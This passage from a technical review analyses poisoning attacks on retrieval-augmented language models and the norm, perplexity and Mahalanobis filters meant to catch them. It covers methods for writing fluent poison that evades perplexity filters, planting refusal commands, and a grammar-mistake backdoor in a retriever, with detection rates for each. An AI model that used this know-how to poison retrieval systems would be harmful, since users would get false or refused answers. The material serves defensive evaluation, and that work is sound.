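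The authors also thought that a norm filter might not detect poisoned passages in retrievers such as ColBERT, which represents a passage by many vectors instead of one and matches them to the question separately. Such a passage has no single norm to check. Their attack on ColBERT was fairly weak, but it still succeeded for 20.1% of questions when they used 50 passages of 250 tokens each.

### Clipping keeps documents and removal deletes them

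A norm filter uses the same measurement as norm clipping, but it deletes passages with long vectors instead of shortening the vectors. For example, a clean passage with a norm of 2.0 and a cosine of 0.9 with a question it answers would score 1.8. Clipping at 1.75 would lower its score to 1.575, which is still higher than the scores of both passages in the earlier example. A filter with a threshold of 1.75 would delete the passage, so no question could retrieve it.

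Removal has an advantage over clipping when the long vector belongs to a planted passage. Clipping leaves the passage in the collection, where it can still reach the top 20 for a question that it closely matches in direction. This presumably happened with the 21 or so questions for which the attack still succeeded at 1.75. A filter would have permanently removed any planted passage above the threshold.

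The figures in the table therefore describe clipping, which removes no passages, rather than a norm filter. The 0.6% is a share of questions, not of planted passages, so it isn't a miss rate. The 3.3 points of lost accuracy aren't a false positive rate, because no clean passages were removed. The paper doesn't report how many Wikipedia passages had norms above any of its limits.

The table shows that, with no attack under way, clipping embedding norms at 2.25 lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, or about 150 questions. Clipping never raises a positive score, so a relevant passage can drop out of the top 20 only if its own norm was above the limit. For at least 150 or so questions, then, every relevant passage that Contriever had found must have had a norm above 2.25. A filter with a threshold of 2.25 or 1.75 would have deleted all of those passages. These questions make up at least 7 or 8% of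 the roughly 1,960 for which Contriever had found a relevant passage. For some of them, another relevant passage might have moved into the top 20 after the deletion, but many questions in this collection have only one.

This is a lower bound because it leaves out relevant passages that were over the limit but stayed in the top 20 after clipping, like the one in the example with a norm of 2.0 and a limit of 1.75. A filter would remove these passages. An operator who set a filter at 1.75, expecting to lose the 3.3 points of accuracy shown in the table, could therefore lose a good deal more.

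Most later tests of the norm defence removed documents with large norms instead of clipping their vectors. Kim and colleagues deleted documents with norms above 1.7, close to the limit that had worked best for clipping. However, they used a Contriever with further training, whose vectors may differ in length from the original's. Ben-Tov and Sharif set their threshold at the largest norm of any clean passage, which spares every clean passage but lets attackers use larger norms than a lower threshold would.

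*RAGSentinel* (2026) describes a defence that still clips long vectors, shortening them to a limit calculated for each question from the documents retrieved. It clips a vector derived from each document's embedding, not the embedding itself. The limit is the median length plus the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the lengths from their median. If five retrieved documents had vectors of length 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 and 3.0, the median would be 1.5, the deviation 0.1 and the limit 1.6. One very long vector hardly affects the median or the deviation, so an operator doesn't need to know in advance how long the poisoned documents' vectors will be. But an attacker can also estimate the limit, and the paper includes an attack designed to stay just below it.

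## Fluent poison and the perplexity filter

A GPT-2 perplexity filter could detect the gibberish of 2023 because the attack wasn't designed to produce readable passages. An attacker can instead have a language model write the poison, or include readability in the attack's optimisation objective. In experiments published between 2024 and 2026, both approaches produced poison whose perplexity overlapped with that of clean documents. The retriever usually returned readable poison less often than gibberish, but the difference was sometimes small.

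### The PoisonedRAG test

In PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues posted in 2024 and presented at USENIX Security in 2025, each poisoned text starts with a part meant to get it retrieved, followed by a false statement of about 30 words written by GPT-4. In the black-box version, which needs no access to the retriever, the first part is the target question. In the white-box version, the attacker has a copy of the retriever and uses gradients to swap tokens in the question for ones that bring the text closer to the original question. On Natural Questions, the swaps raised the poisoned texts' share of the top five results from 96% to 100%, but the attack's success rate stayed at 97%.

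Zou and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO by scoring every clean text in the database and every poisoned one. Natural Questions had about 2.7 million clean texts and 500 poisoned ones for each version of the attack. For each dataset, the researchers drew ROC curves, which plot the share of poisoned texts caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under a ROC curve is the AUROC.

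On Natural Questions, any perplexity threshold low enough to catch most of the poison also flagged a large share of the clean texts. Zou and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-4 writes well and a question is normal text, so nothing in a black-box document is improbable. The AUROC was slightly higher for the white-box version, and they inferred that swapping tokens had damaged the text a little.

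Their conclusion applies only to the end of the curve where the filter catches nearly all the poison. Catching half of it might still be useful, because only two or three of the five planted texts would remain, and the attack was most reliable when more than three of the five retrieved texts were poisoned. But even with a false positive rate of 1%, the filter would discard about 26,800 clean texts to catch at most 500 poisoned ones.

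Zou and colleagues also tried a gentler white-box attack that replaces words with synonyms. On MS MARCO, the poison's share of the top five results fell from 94% to 84%, and the success rate fell from 90% to 84%. On HotpotQA, the success rate rose from 94% to 98%.

### A tokeniser in place of a language model

The "cl100k_base model" that supposedly computed these perplexities is a tokeniser from OpenAI's tiktoken library, so it can't assign probabilities. The wording is the same in the preprint by Zou and colleagues and in the published paper. Zhang and colleagues report using a language model, Llama 2, to compute the perplexities in their 2025 benchmark of thirteen attacks.

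Zou and colleagues may have used one of the OpenAI language models that rely on this tokeniser, such as GPT-3.5, and given the wrong name, in which case the curves may be sound. The published description also fits another possibility, that they calculated something else from the tokens, such as how common each one is. A score of that kind ignores word order, so it would be the same for a sentence and for its words shuffled, and the curves would be no evidence of how a real perplexity filter performs.

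The two versions of the attack could differ only slightly in perplexity even when a proper language model measures it. Suppose a poisoned text has 50 tokens, ten of them in the retrieval part. If the attacker replaced all ten with tokens a thousand times less probable, the text's perplexity would rise by a factor of 1000^(10/50), or about 4, which a filter should notice. If the attacker replaced only three, it would rise by a factor of about 1.5. The white-box attack starts from the question and may leave much of it intact, so it may replace only a few tokens.

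Qian (2026) got a very different result in *SilentRetrieval* after re-implementing PoisonedRAG and scoring its poisoned texts with GPT-2. The poisoned texts had an average perplexity of 412.6, against 28.4 for clean passages from Natural Questions. A threshold of 50 caught 78.6% of the poisoned texts and would remove slightly less than 5% of the clean passages, since 95% of those scored below 48.6.

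However, the two tests probably didn't use the same kind of text. Qian's version of PoisonedRAG took 12 minutes per document. The original white-box attack took 26 seconds, and the black-box attack took about a millionth of a second once GPT-4 had written the false statement. Human raters gave Qian's PoisonedRAG texts 2.83 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.52 for clean passages. A GPT-4 paragraph with a question in front of it is unlikely to score that low, so Qian presumably ran a white-box attack that garbled the text more than the original did.

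The claim that perplexity can't detect the black-box version is still believable without the curves, because the text is a normal question followed by normal prose, and language models assign high probability to both. The claim that gradients barely change the perplexity is much weaker, given Qian's result. The exact shape of the curves and the areas under them are unreliable. It is better to score the attack's texts with a known model, as a re-evaluation in October 2026 did by running GPT-2 on the passages Zou and colleagues had released.

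### Nonsense that a language model finds probable

PoisonedRAG can use ordinary prose because the attacker knows the exact question. It is harder to write one fluent document that a retriever will return for many questions. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Controlled Generation of Natural Adversarial Documents for Stealthy Retrieval Poisoning*, attempted this with the method that Kim and colleagues later tested as AdvDecoding. They chose ten trigger words or names, such as "spotify" and "olympics", and wrote one document of up to 32 tokens for each. They wanted Contriever to retrieve that document from among millions of MS MARCO passages for any query containing the trigger.

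They first measured how well a perplexity filter handles gradient-optimised text. 99% of MS MARCO documents had a GPT-2 perplexity below 220, while the lowest score for a gradient-optimised document was 1,308. Any threshold between those values would catch all of these poisoned documents and remove at most 1% of the clean ones, or up to 88,000 in a collection of 8.8 million. This is the strongest evidence for the filter, and it supplies the threshold and false positive rate that the 2023 experiment lacked.

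They then wrote documents using only tokens that GPT-2 considered likely to come next, choosing the combinations closest to the target queries. One document contains "Is Xbox the new Xbox for Xboxes in a lot". This is nonsense, but its perplexity is within the range of real documents. The repetition probably lowers it, because a language model assigns a high probability to "Xbox" when the word has just appeared several times.

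The full attack also uses a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to check whether the text is unintelligible, and favours text that passes this check. One of its documents begins "Spotify is not just a playlist or a streaming app". Llama proposed the tokens for these documents, but GPT-2 gave them perplexities in the normal range too, so the attacker didn't need to use the defender's model.

The table shows how often the retriever returned each kind of document. Search width is the number of candidate texts the attack keeps at each step, and a wider search takes more computation.

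| Type of document | Search width | Ranked first | In top 10 | In top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sentence repeating the trigger | none | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| Gradient-optimised | 10 | 55% | 69% | 86% |
| Probable tokens | 10 | 38% | 63% | 85% |
| Probable tokens | 50 | 53% | 73% | 90% |
| Probable tokens, judged readable | 10 | 31% | 57% | 84% |
| Probable tokens, judged readable | 50 | 37% | 64% | 88% |

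With a search width of 10 for both, readable documents reached the top ten for 57% of queries, 12 percentage points less than gradient-optimised ones. Widening the search to 50 cut the gap to 5 points, so an attacker can recover most of the loss by using more compute, though first place was harder to regain. The GPT-4o sentences were the most natural, but they rarely reached the top ten because repeating a trigger word isn't enough to match such varied queries.

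Requiring readable text weakened the attack much more when the attacker had no trigger word and wanted to reach any query. With 500 planted documents, at least one reached the top ten for 25% of queries when the attack used probable tokens, but for only 8% when the text also had to be readable. For gradient-optimised documents, the figure was 1%. That is far below the 99.4% that Zhong and colleagues reported for the top 20, probably because their passages relied on long vectors and this test scaled every vector to the same length.

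Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov also tried a stronger filter, which asked both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B three yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it was gibberish, and counted the favourable answers. It removed all the trigger-word nonsense that had evaded the perplexity filter, with a false positive rate of zero. Catching 20% of the readable poisoned documents meant removing 6% of the clean ones, and catching 70% meant removing 16%, or about 1.4 million clean documents in a collection of this size.

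The readable documents written for Contriever reached the top ten for only about 2% of queries on two other retrievers, so the attacker has to know which retriever the system uses, or at least be able to query it. The experiments measured only retrieval, so the documents didn't have to contain a false answer. Adding one would leave fewer of the 32 tokens for matching the queries.

### Junk with the perplexity of a short question

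An attacker may want to fill search results with useless documents rather than spread a false claim. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2025) studies such an attack, which needs no knowledge of users' queries. It takes a real document and looks for different tokens that give nearly the same embedding, so the junk ranks close to the document it imitates. In a RAG system, such junk could push out a relevant document, though it wouldn't supply a wrong answer.

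The experiments targeted a retriever called SimLM on six datasets, with up to 100 queries sampled from each. For each query, the attack imitated the top-ranked document. Perplexity was measured with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and the attack was compared with a standard gradient-based one.

| Dataset | Average perplexity, gradient attack | Average perplexity, new attack | In top 10, gradient attack | In top 10, new attack |
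|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 19 | 6,033 | 189 | 68% | 43% |
| TREC DL 20 | 6,391 | 166 | 62% | 50% |
| Natural Questions | 8,022 | 231 | 77% | 49% |
| Quora | 59,469 | 462 | 53% | 32% |
| FiQA | 6,072 | 159 | 58% | 37% |
| Touché-2020 | 14,038 | 522 | 45% | 42% |

The new attack cut average perplexity by a factor of at least 26 on every dataset. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues call the two attacks comparably effective, which is fair for the top 50 results, where each attack did better on some datasets. In the top ten, the new attack did worse on all six datasets, by 3 to 28 points. The top-ten results matter more for a RAG system, which usually passes only the first five or ten documents to the language model.

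On Quora, the perplexities of the junk overlapped so much with those of the genuine top-ranked documents that a filter would struggle to tell them apart. But Quora is a favourable case for the attacker because its documents are questions averaging 11 words, and a single unusual word can greatly raise the perplexity of such a short text. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues show the overlap only for this dataset and give no threshold or false positive rate.

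The result may not hold for longer documents. On Natural Questions, the junk had an average perplexity of 231. Qian's averages for clean passages from the same source were 28.4 with GPT-2 and 22.7 with Llama-2-7B. Perplexities from different models are only roughly comparable, but the junk scored eight to ten times as high, and the choice of model probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A threshold of 50 would probably catch most of the junk, but a threshold of 200 would let through the average junk document on three of the six datasets.

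Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues also tested a cruder method that replaced 30% of a document's tokens at random. On Natural Questions, the altered documents had an average perplexity of 2,889. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, but it is still sensitive to text that is partly gibberish. If the white-box version of PoisonedRAG had turned its questions into near-random tokens, its documents should have had high perplexity under a real language model.

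### An attack with a perplexity limit

Qian's own attack, SilentRetrieval, starts with the passage that the retriever already ranks first for a question and edits it while keeping its GPT-2 perplexity within a limit. The default limit is 50, the same threshold at which the filter caught most of Qian's PoisonedRAG texts. A language model then adds a sentence asserting the wrong answer in the style of the passage.

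In a collection of 361,000 passages for Natural Questions, with one planted document for each of 3,452 questions, planted documents reached the top ten results for 84.6% of questions. GPT-4 judged that the system endorsed the wrong answer for 57.5%. The planted documents had an average perplexity of 32.4, close to the clean documents' average of 28.4.

Qian tested four filters against this attack and three older attacks. GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, can also limit perplexity. The RAGuard-style detector is a simplified version that Qian trained on 2023-style gibberish. The Mahalanobis filter measures how far a document's embedding is from the normal range, adjusting for how much embeddings usually vary.

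| Attack | GPT-2 perplexity above 50 | GPT-4 as judge | RAGuard-style detector | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 gibberish | 94.2% | 89.3% | 67.8% | 72.4% |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 71.4% | 52.3% | 58.9% |
| GASLITE | 12.3% | 24.6% | 41.7% | 38.4% |
| SilentRetrieval | 8.7% | 14.2% | 34.2% | 31.6% |

The figures are the shares of poisoned documents each filter caught. (The paper's main text attributes the 94.2% to another attack, Joint-GCG, but its results table lists it under the 2023 gibberish.) The filters that caught the most gibberish caught the fewest SilentRetrieval documents. The RAGuard-style and Mahalanobis filters caught about a third of the SilentRetrieval documents, but Qian gives no false positive rates for them, so they may have flagged more documents of every kind.

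The perplexity filter caught 8.7% of the SilentRetrieval documents (about 300) but also removed almost 5% of the clean passages (about 18,000). The ratio of the percentage of clean passages removed to the percentage of poisoned documents removed is nearly 0.6, where random deletion would give 1. At the same threshold, the ratio for Qian's PoisonedRAG texts is about 0.06.

It may seem odd that the filter caught any of these documents, since the attack rejects text with a perplexity above 50. Qian wrote separate scoring code for the defender, and the two programs could differ in how they cleaned the text, cut it into tokens or set the boundaries of a passage. An attacker who wanted a safety margin could aim for a lower perplexity:

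| Attacker's perplexity limit | Average perplexity | Poison in top 10 | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.7 | 76.3% | 49.2% |
| 50 | 32.4 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 80 | 53.7 | 87.9% | 59.1% |

Lowering the limit from 50 to 30 reduced the attacker's results by about 8 points on both measures. The poison was then more predictable than the average clean passage, and it still reached the top ten for three-quarters of the questions. An operator can't respond by lowering the filter's threshold to 30, because that is barely above the clean average and the filter would remove a large part of the collection.

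Keeping the documents fluent reduces the attack's success only modestly here. Joint-GCG, which optimises for both the retriever and the language model without a perplexity limit, got the wrong answer endorsed for 62.8% of questions, about 5 points more than SilentRetrieval, but its documents had an average perplexity of 156.3. SilentRetrieval's documents reached the top ten slightly more often. Qian re-implemented all the rival attacks and allowed each only one document per question, so these comparisons may understate what the rival attacks can do. PoisonedRAG's success rate was 48.2% under these rules, compared with the 97% that Zou and colleagues got with five documents and a looser test of success.

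The attacker can't skip the optimisation and just add a false sentence to a real passage. When Qian tried this, the average perplexity fell to 26.1, but the documents reached the top ten for only 38.2% of questions. Even an added sentence that fits the subject changes the embedding of the whole passage.

Human readers did little better than the perplexity filter. Ten annotators with experience in language research rated 150 SilentRetrieval documents and 150 clean ones. Their combined ratings marked 14.7% of the SilentRetrieval documents and 7.3% of the clean ones as suspicious. With samples of this size, the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.064).

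## Retrievers for which the embedding norm reveals little

A norm filter doesn't use the text, so it could in principle catch fluent poisoned documents that a perplexity filter misses. This works only if the retriever ranks documents by dot product, its document vectors differ in length, and longer vectors help the attacker. The 2023 attack on Contriever met these conditions because each planted passage had to score well on many different questions. Many current embedding models and attacks don't meet them.

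### Embedding models that return vectors of length 1

Some embedding models normalise every vector to length 1, so the norms a filter measures differ only by rounding error. One vector may have a computed length of 0.9999999 and another 1.0000001, a difference unrelated to poisoning. An operator who set the threshold at the 99th percentile of clean norms might see the filter remove about 1% of the collection and wrongly conclude that it was working.

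Several major providers sell embeddings normalised to length 1. According to OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ*, the company's models return such vectors by default, even when the user asks for vectors with fewer entries. Voyage AI also normalises its embeddings, and Anthropic's *Before implementing embeddings* repeats this in example code for a later Voyage model, voyage-3.5.

Models that operators can run themselves are also often used with normalised embeddings or cosine similarity. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) used BGE-M3, an open-weight model, with normalised vectors of 1,024 entries. In *Cosine or Dot Product?*, RonanMcGovern asked whether users could take the dot product of another model's raw embeddings. Nomic AI, which developed that model, replied that they should normalise the embeddings or use cosine similarity.

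The similarity function named in a system's settings does not always show whether embedding norms vary. OpenAI and Voyage both say that the dot product is faster to compute than cosine and gives the same result for their vectors. A database set to "dot product" may therefore contain only vectors of length 1.

Google's gemini-embedding-001 is a partial exception. Agno's *Gemini Embedder*, a documentation page for an AI agent framework, says that Google requires users to normalise this model's vectors themselves if they have fewer than 3,072 entries. Agno's software requests 1,536 entries by default and returns them unchanged. If an operator didn't normalise these vectors and ranked by dot product, their norms would affect the ranking. An attacker might still gain little, because if the 1,536-entry vector is simply the first part of a vector with norm 1, its norm can't exceed 1. Google's *Embeddings*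 lists a newer model, gemini-embedding-2, but the older one is still available.

The embedding norm still affects ranking in some well-known research retrievers, including Contriever and DPR, which rank by dot product. *LLM-Augmented Retrieval* (2024) lists DRAGON as another. This effect disappears only when the system normalises the document embeddings. Normalising only the question embedding, as in retrievers that Feng and Watanabe tested, gives the same ranking as a dot-product retriever.

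Customers of an embedding service usually receive only normalised vectors, so they can't check the original norms. Those norms might not mean much even if they could. Feng and Watanabe measured how strongly the training objective responds to changes in the norm of a document's embedding. For Contriever, the value was about 10⁻²⁰ under cosine similarity, which is effectively zero, and about 10⁻³·⁵ under the dot product. Training with cosine similarity therefore does nothing to make the norm meaningful.

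### A backdoor that responds to grammar mistakes

Even when a retriever ranks by dot product and its vectors vary in length, an attack may not need long vectors. In *Whispers in Grammars* (also known as *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers*), Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) corrupted the training of DPR by introducing grammar mistakes into 20% of the training examples, in both the question and the passage that answers it. The retriever learned to match questions containing mistakes with passages containing mistakes. The researchers then planted 10,000 passages with similar mistakes among 21 million from Wikipedia.

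For correctly written Natural Questions queries, at least one planted passage reached the top ten 0.9% of the time, about the same as the 0.7% for a retriever without the backdoor. When the queries contained mistakes, the rate rose to 26.1%. On SQuAD, another set of questions about Wikipedia, mistakes raised the rate from 2.2% to 60.9%.

Long and colleagues compared the embedding norms of planted passages with those of 210,000 ordinary ones and found them difficult to tell apart. They show this in a plot but don't report a threshold or a miss rate. They also say the norms came from GPT-2. If so, they measured the wrong vectors, because ranking uses DPR's. The wording may just be loose, since the same sentence covers the likelihood scores, which did come from GPT-2.

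The result is plausible either way, because the planted passages were real Wikipedia passages with some words changed, and nobody had optimised them to have long vectors. The backdoor could in theory have taught DPR to give ungrammatical passages longer vectors, but this would also have raised their scores for many correctly written questions, so a backdoor that stays hidden until a user makes a mistake has to work mainly through the direction of the vectors.

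GPT-2's likelihood scores didn't separate the planted passages from clean ones either, although they easily picked out ten gibberish passages from the 2023 attack. Paraphrasing the users' questions with ChatGPT worked much better, cutting the share of questions with a planted passage in the top ten from 8.7% to 0.2% in a smaller collection. The attack requires far more access than planting documents does, because the attacker has to corrupt a large part of the retriever's training data.

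### Poison aimed at a single question

An attacker who targets one question can start the poisoned document with that question, as in the black-box version of PoisonedRAG. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on medical questions, appending text such as invented personal details or false statements about unrelated subjects. Across 225 combinations of collection, retriever, question set and appended text, the poisoned document ranked first or second for 58% to 100% of questions.

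Their explanation is that the appended text moves the vector at nearly a right angle to the question's vector. If the question has vector q and the appended text adds v, the document's score is

q · (q + v) = q · q + q · v

When v is perpendicular to q, the last term is zero and the document scores as well as an exact copy of the question. In one test with Contriever, q · q averaged 2.95 and the appended text changed the score by only 0.05 to 0.13.

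Clean passages are weak competition for a poisoned document. For one set of medical exam questions, the textbook passages that Contriever retrieved had vectors at an average angle of 71° to the question's. They scored 0.98, while the question scored 3.49 against itself. A poisoned document whose vector was as long as a clean passage's would outrank it at any angle below 71°.

Xian and colleagues then tested whether embedding norms could be used to detect this poison. The norm check caught less than 50% of it in every case with MedCPT, a biomedical retriever, and Specter, a scientific one. With Contriever it caught more than 95%. Poison aimed at a single question doesn't need a long vector, but it can still have an unusual norm under some retrievers. The paper doesn't give a false positive rate for the norm check, so the check may also have removed many clean documents when it caught 95% of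 the poison.

### Scoring direction instead of length

Xian and colleagues proposed replacing the norm with a Mahalanobis distance, the measure behind one of the filters that Qian tested. It gives more weight to directions in which clean vectors vary little. For a document vector x, the score is

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average vector of a set of known clean documents and Σ describes how those vectors vary.

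In a two-dimensional example, clean vectors average (3, 3), with a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, and the two coordinates vary independently. The vectors (3.5, 3) and (3, 3.5) both have a norm of 4.61, so a norm filter treats them the same. Their squared Mahalanobis distances from the mean are 0.25 and 25, because a shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation along the first axis and five along the second.

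With a threshold at the 95th percentile of the clean documents' scores, this method caught over 98% of the poisoned documents with MedCPT and Specter. However, it requires the operator to already have clean documents for the questions that need protection.

Another method, DRS, also looks for shifts in directions where clean documents vary little. Kumar and Sahaym attribute it to *Understanding Data Poisoning Attacks for RAG* and re-implemented it for a retriever with vectors of length 1. They fitted it to clean documents retrieved for 20 questions, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%, and tested it on other questions using PoisonedRAG's black-box attack. Deleting documents at random would give 1 in the last column.

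| Collection | Poison missed | Clean documents removed | Clean share removed per share of poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 70.0% | 3.5% | 0.12 |
| Financial | 83.3% | 9.4% | 0.56 |
| Legal | 81.6% | 12.8% | 0.70 |
| General (Natural Questions) | 85.4% | 15.4% | 1.05 |

DRS removed an average of 10.3% of clean documents instead of the intended 1%. On the general collection, it did slightly worse than deleting documents at random. Xian and colleagues used a somewhat different score, other retrievers and clean documents chosen for the protected questions, so these findings don't directly contradict theirs. But these findings do suggest that a score fitted to some questions may not work for others.

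Such scores also need a lot of clean data. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym fitted DRS to only 199 clean documents, with 384 entries in each vector. That many documents can vary in at most 198 independent directions, so their variance in the remaining directions is zero and almost any new document looks abnormal. The filter removed 52% to 99% of clean documents, depending on the collection. Xian and colleagues guard against this by adding a little variance in every direction, a technique called shrinkage.

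### What makes a clean passage's vector long

A norm filter on a dot-product retriever removes the clean passages with the longest vectors. There is little direct evidence about what those passages have in common, and most of it concerns Contriever.

Contriever tends to give relevant passages longer vectors. Feng and Watanabe suggest that vector length may reflect how specific a passage is or how much information it contains, but this is their interpretation of the search results, and they did not test it separately. They also measured the gap in vector length between relevant and irrelevant documents. Larger gaps tended to go with a larger advantage for a version of Contriever trained to use document vector length over one trained with cosine similarity (a correlation of 0.57).

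Using the norm of the document embedding helped most on material unlike the training data. On BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning, it raised nDCG@10 from 0.074 to 0.127. On searches similar to the training data, the gain was only 1 or 2%. A norm filter may therefore do the most harm to retrieval in specialised collections, where the norm contributes most to finding the right document. An operator could check this in advance by comparing the norms of documents known to be relevant with those of the rest.

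Xian and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that Contriever produces embeddings with larger norms for longer texts. They didn't see this pattern with MedCPT. If they are right, a norm filter would mainly remove long passages, and splitting the documents into passages of equal length would reduce the problem.

However, judging by the reported averages, text length can't be the whole explanation. The square root of q · q gives a typical norm for the questions, and combining it with the angles and scores gives an approximate norm for the clean passages that Contriever retrieved. The norms come to about 1.9 to 3.4 for the questions and 1.5 to 1.6 for the textbook passages. The questions in one set have a norm of about 2.1, even though they average only 17 tokens, far fewer than a typical textbook passage.

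This could also explain why the norm check worked so well with Contriever. If a poisoned document starts with the question, its vector would include the question's long vector, and adding a perpendicular component can only make it longer. But the same calculation also gives MedCPT's questions longer vectors than its passages, and the norm check failed with MedCPT. MedCPT encodes questions and documents with separate models, so the length of a question's vector may reveal little about a document that contains the question.

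There is even less evidence on whether rare words or particular subjects produce long vectors. An operator considering a norm filter can see what it would remove by reading the passages with the largest norms.

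## Relevant documents lost at fixed thresholds: measurements from 2025

In July 2025, Kim and colleagues used both filters to remove documents, with thresholds fixed in advance, and measured the effect on ordinary searches. None of the experiments described so far had measured this. The 2023 paper came closest, but it clipped long vectors instead of removing documents. Kim and colleagues recorded nDCG@10, which falls when a filter removes a relevant document. With Contriever, the norm filter lowered the score by 13% to 37% even when there was no attack. The perplexity filter barely lowered the score, but it missed many of the fluent poisoned documents.

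### The set-up

Kim and colleagues drew 200 test questions at random from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, whose collections hold about 2.6, 5.2 and 8.8 million documents. They used two retrievers, DPR and a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO. Both ranked documents by dot product and fetched ten per question. When a filter removed some of these, similar documents replaced them.

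The tests covered three attacks. PoisonedRAG used five documents per question, or 1,000 per collection, each consisting of 30 gradient-optimised tokens and a false statement. Phantom targeted every question containing a trigger, here the word "iPhone", with only five documents in total. Each had 128 tokens optimised for the retriever and 16 for the language model, followed by a command to refuse to answer. AdvDecoding also used five documents, with the same trigger and command, but its text was more readable. Its documents ranged from 50 to 170 tokens.

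To set off the trigger attacks, the researchers appended "iPhone" to the questions. This makes searches worse even without an attack, lowering Contriever's nDCG@10 on Natural Questions from 0.488 to 0.444. The trigger attacks therefore need their own baseline.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-2 to score perplexity and set the threshold at 200 because Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov had found in a 2024 paper that gradient-optimised documents scored above 1,000 on MS MARCO. That finding suggests the filter will catch gibberish, but not that it will spare clean text. The same paper found that 99% of MS MARCO documents scored below 220, so a threshold of 200 should remove only slightly more than 1% of that collection.

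The norm thresholds were 1.7 for Contriever and 13 for DPR. Kim and colleagues give no reason for either.

### The norm filter on Contriever

The table gives nDCG@10 with and without the norm filter, first when there is no attack and then under PoisonedRAG.

| Collection | No attack, no filter | No attack, norm filter | PoisonedRAG, no filter | PoisonedRAG, norm filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.488 | 0.425 | 0.196 | 0.424 |
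| HotpotQA | 0.604 | 0.383 | 0.237 | 0.383 |
| MS MARCO | 0.515 | 0.432 | 0.220 | 0.468 |

With no attack, the filter lowered the score by 13% on Natural Questions, 37% on HotpotQA and 16% on MS MARCO. The MS MARCO figure is doubtful. The filter removed all the PoisonedRAG documents, so the ten documents left for each question should have been the same with and without the attack, but the score was 0.468 with the attack and 0.432 without it. At least one of these scores must be wrong. If 0.468 is correct for both, the filter lowered the MS MARCO score by only 9%.

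The paper doesn't report how many relevant documents the norm filter removed, but its scores imply a minimum number of affected questions. A question's nDCG@10 falls only if the filter removes a relevant document, and it can't fall by more than 1. An average fall of 0.221 over 200 HotpotQA questions therefore means at least 44 of them lost a relevant document. On Natural Questions, the minimum is 13. The actual numbers are probably much higher, because most affected questions lose only part of their score.

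HotpotQA may have suffered most because its questions need facts from more than one article, so the filter can remove more than one relevant document per question. Feng and Watanabe's results are consistent with this, since ignoring vector length hurt Contriever's answers far more on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions. The 13% loss on Natural Questions is about twice the 6% loss from clipping in 2023, although the two experiments used different measures and different versions of Contriever.

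The norm filter removed 100% of the poisoned documents in eight of the nine combinations of attack and collection, and 95% for AdvDecoding on HotpotQA. So a norm filter can catch fluent poison with a suitable retriever. It also caught PoisonedRAG documents written for a single question, a narrow kind of poison that Zhong and colleagues had expected to be harder to detect this way. However, none of the attackers in this test tried to keep their documents' vectors short.

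Judged by nDCG@10 alone, the filter is usually not worth using. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG lowered the scores of the questions it targeted by an average of 0.292, while the filter lowered scores across all questions by 0.063. The filter is therefore worthwhile only if attackers target more than about 22% of all questions. On HotpotQA, the threshold is about 60%.

But nDCG@10 understates the harm of poisoning, because a false document in the prompt does more harm than a missing one. Without a defence, PoisonedRAG made the system give the attack's wrong answer to 84.5% of questions in both collections. The problem is even clearer with AdvDecoding, which lowered nDCG@10 on Natural Questions by only 0.034, half as much as the norm filter lowered it, yet the system refused to answer 44% of the questions. An operator who expects such attacks might reasonably accept a worse ranking.

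An operator might not have to accept this much loss. The experiment used a single threshold, and the paper doesn't give the norms of the poisoned documents. If the shortest poisoned vector had a norm of 2.5, a threshold of 2.4 would have caught all the same poison and spared every clean document between 1.7 and 2.4. The threshold of 1.7 may have been too low, because the figures that Xian and colleagues reported for Contriever imply norms of about 1.5 to 1.6 for the clean textbook passages it retrieved, just below the threshold. Their Contriever may differ from this one, though, and measuring the norms of a few documents would have settled the question.

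### The norm filter on DPR

With DPR, the norm filter removed almost none of the poisoned documents. The table counts every appearance in the top ten results across all 200 questions, so one document can be counted many times. The last column is calculated from the filtering rates.

| Attack | Collection | Poisoned appearances before filtering | Filtering rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | 773 | 0.019 | about 15 fewer |
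| PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA | 903 | 0.001 | about 1 fewer |
| PoisonedRAG | MS MARCO | 773 | 0.019 | about 15 fewer |
| Phantom | Natural Questions | 145 | −0.028 | about 4 more |
| Phantom | HotpotQA | 447 | −0.018 | about 8 more |
| Phantom | MS MARCO | 246 | 0.134 | about 33 fewer |
| AdvDecoding | Natural Questions | 84 | 0.000 | none |
| AdvDecoding | HotpotQA | 133 | −0.023 | about 3 more |
| AdvDecoding | MS MARCO | 70 | −0.014 | about 1 more |

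The filtering rate is negative in four of the nine combinations, where refilling the top ten added more poisoned documents than the filter removed.

For the trigger attacks, the filter probably removed nothing in these cases. Phantom used five documents, and the norm of each doesn't depend on the question. A filter that removes one of them therefore removes it from every list, which would normally cause a large drop. The rate of 0.134 for Phantom on MS MARCO might be such a case, with one of the five above the threshold, or it might be a copying error, because the nDCG figure next to it in the paper is also 0.134.

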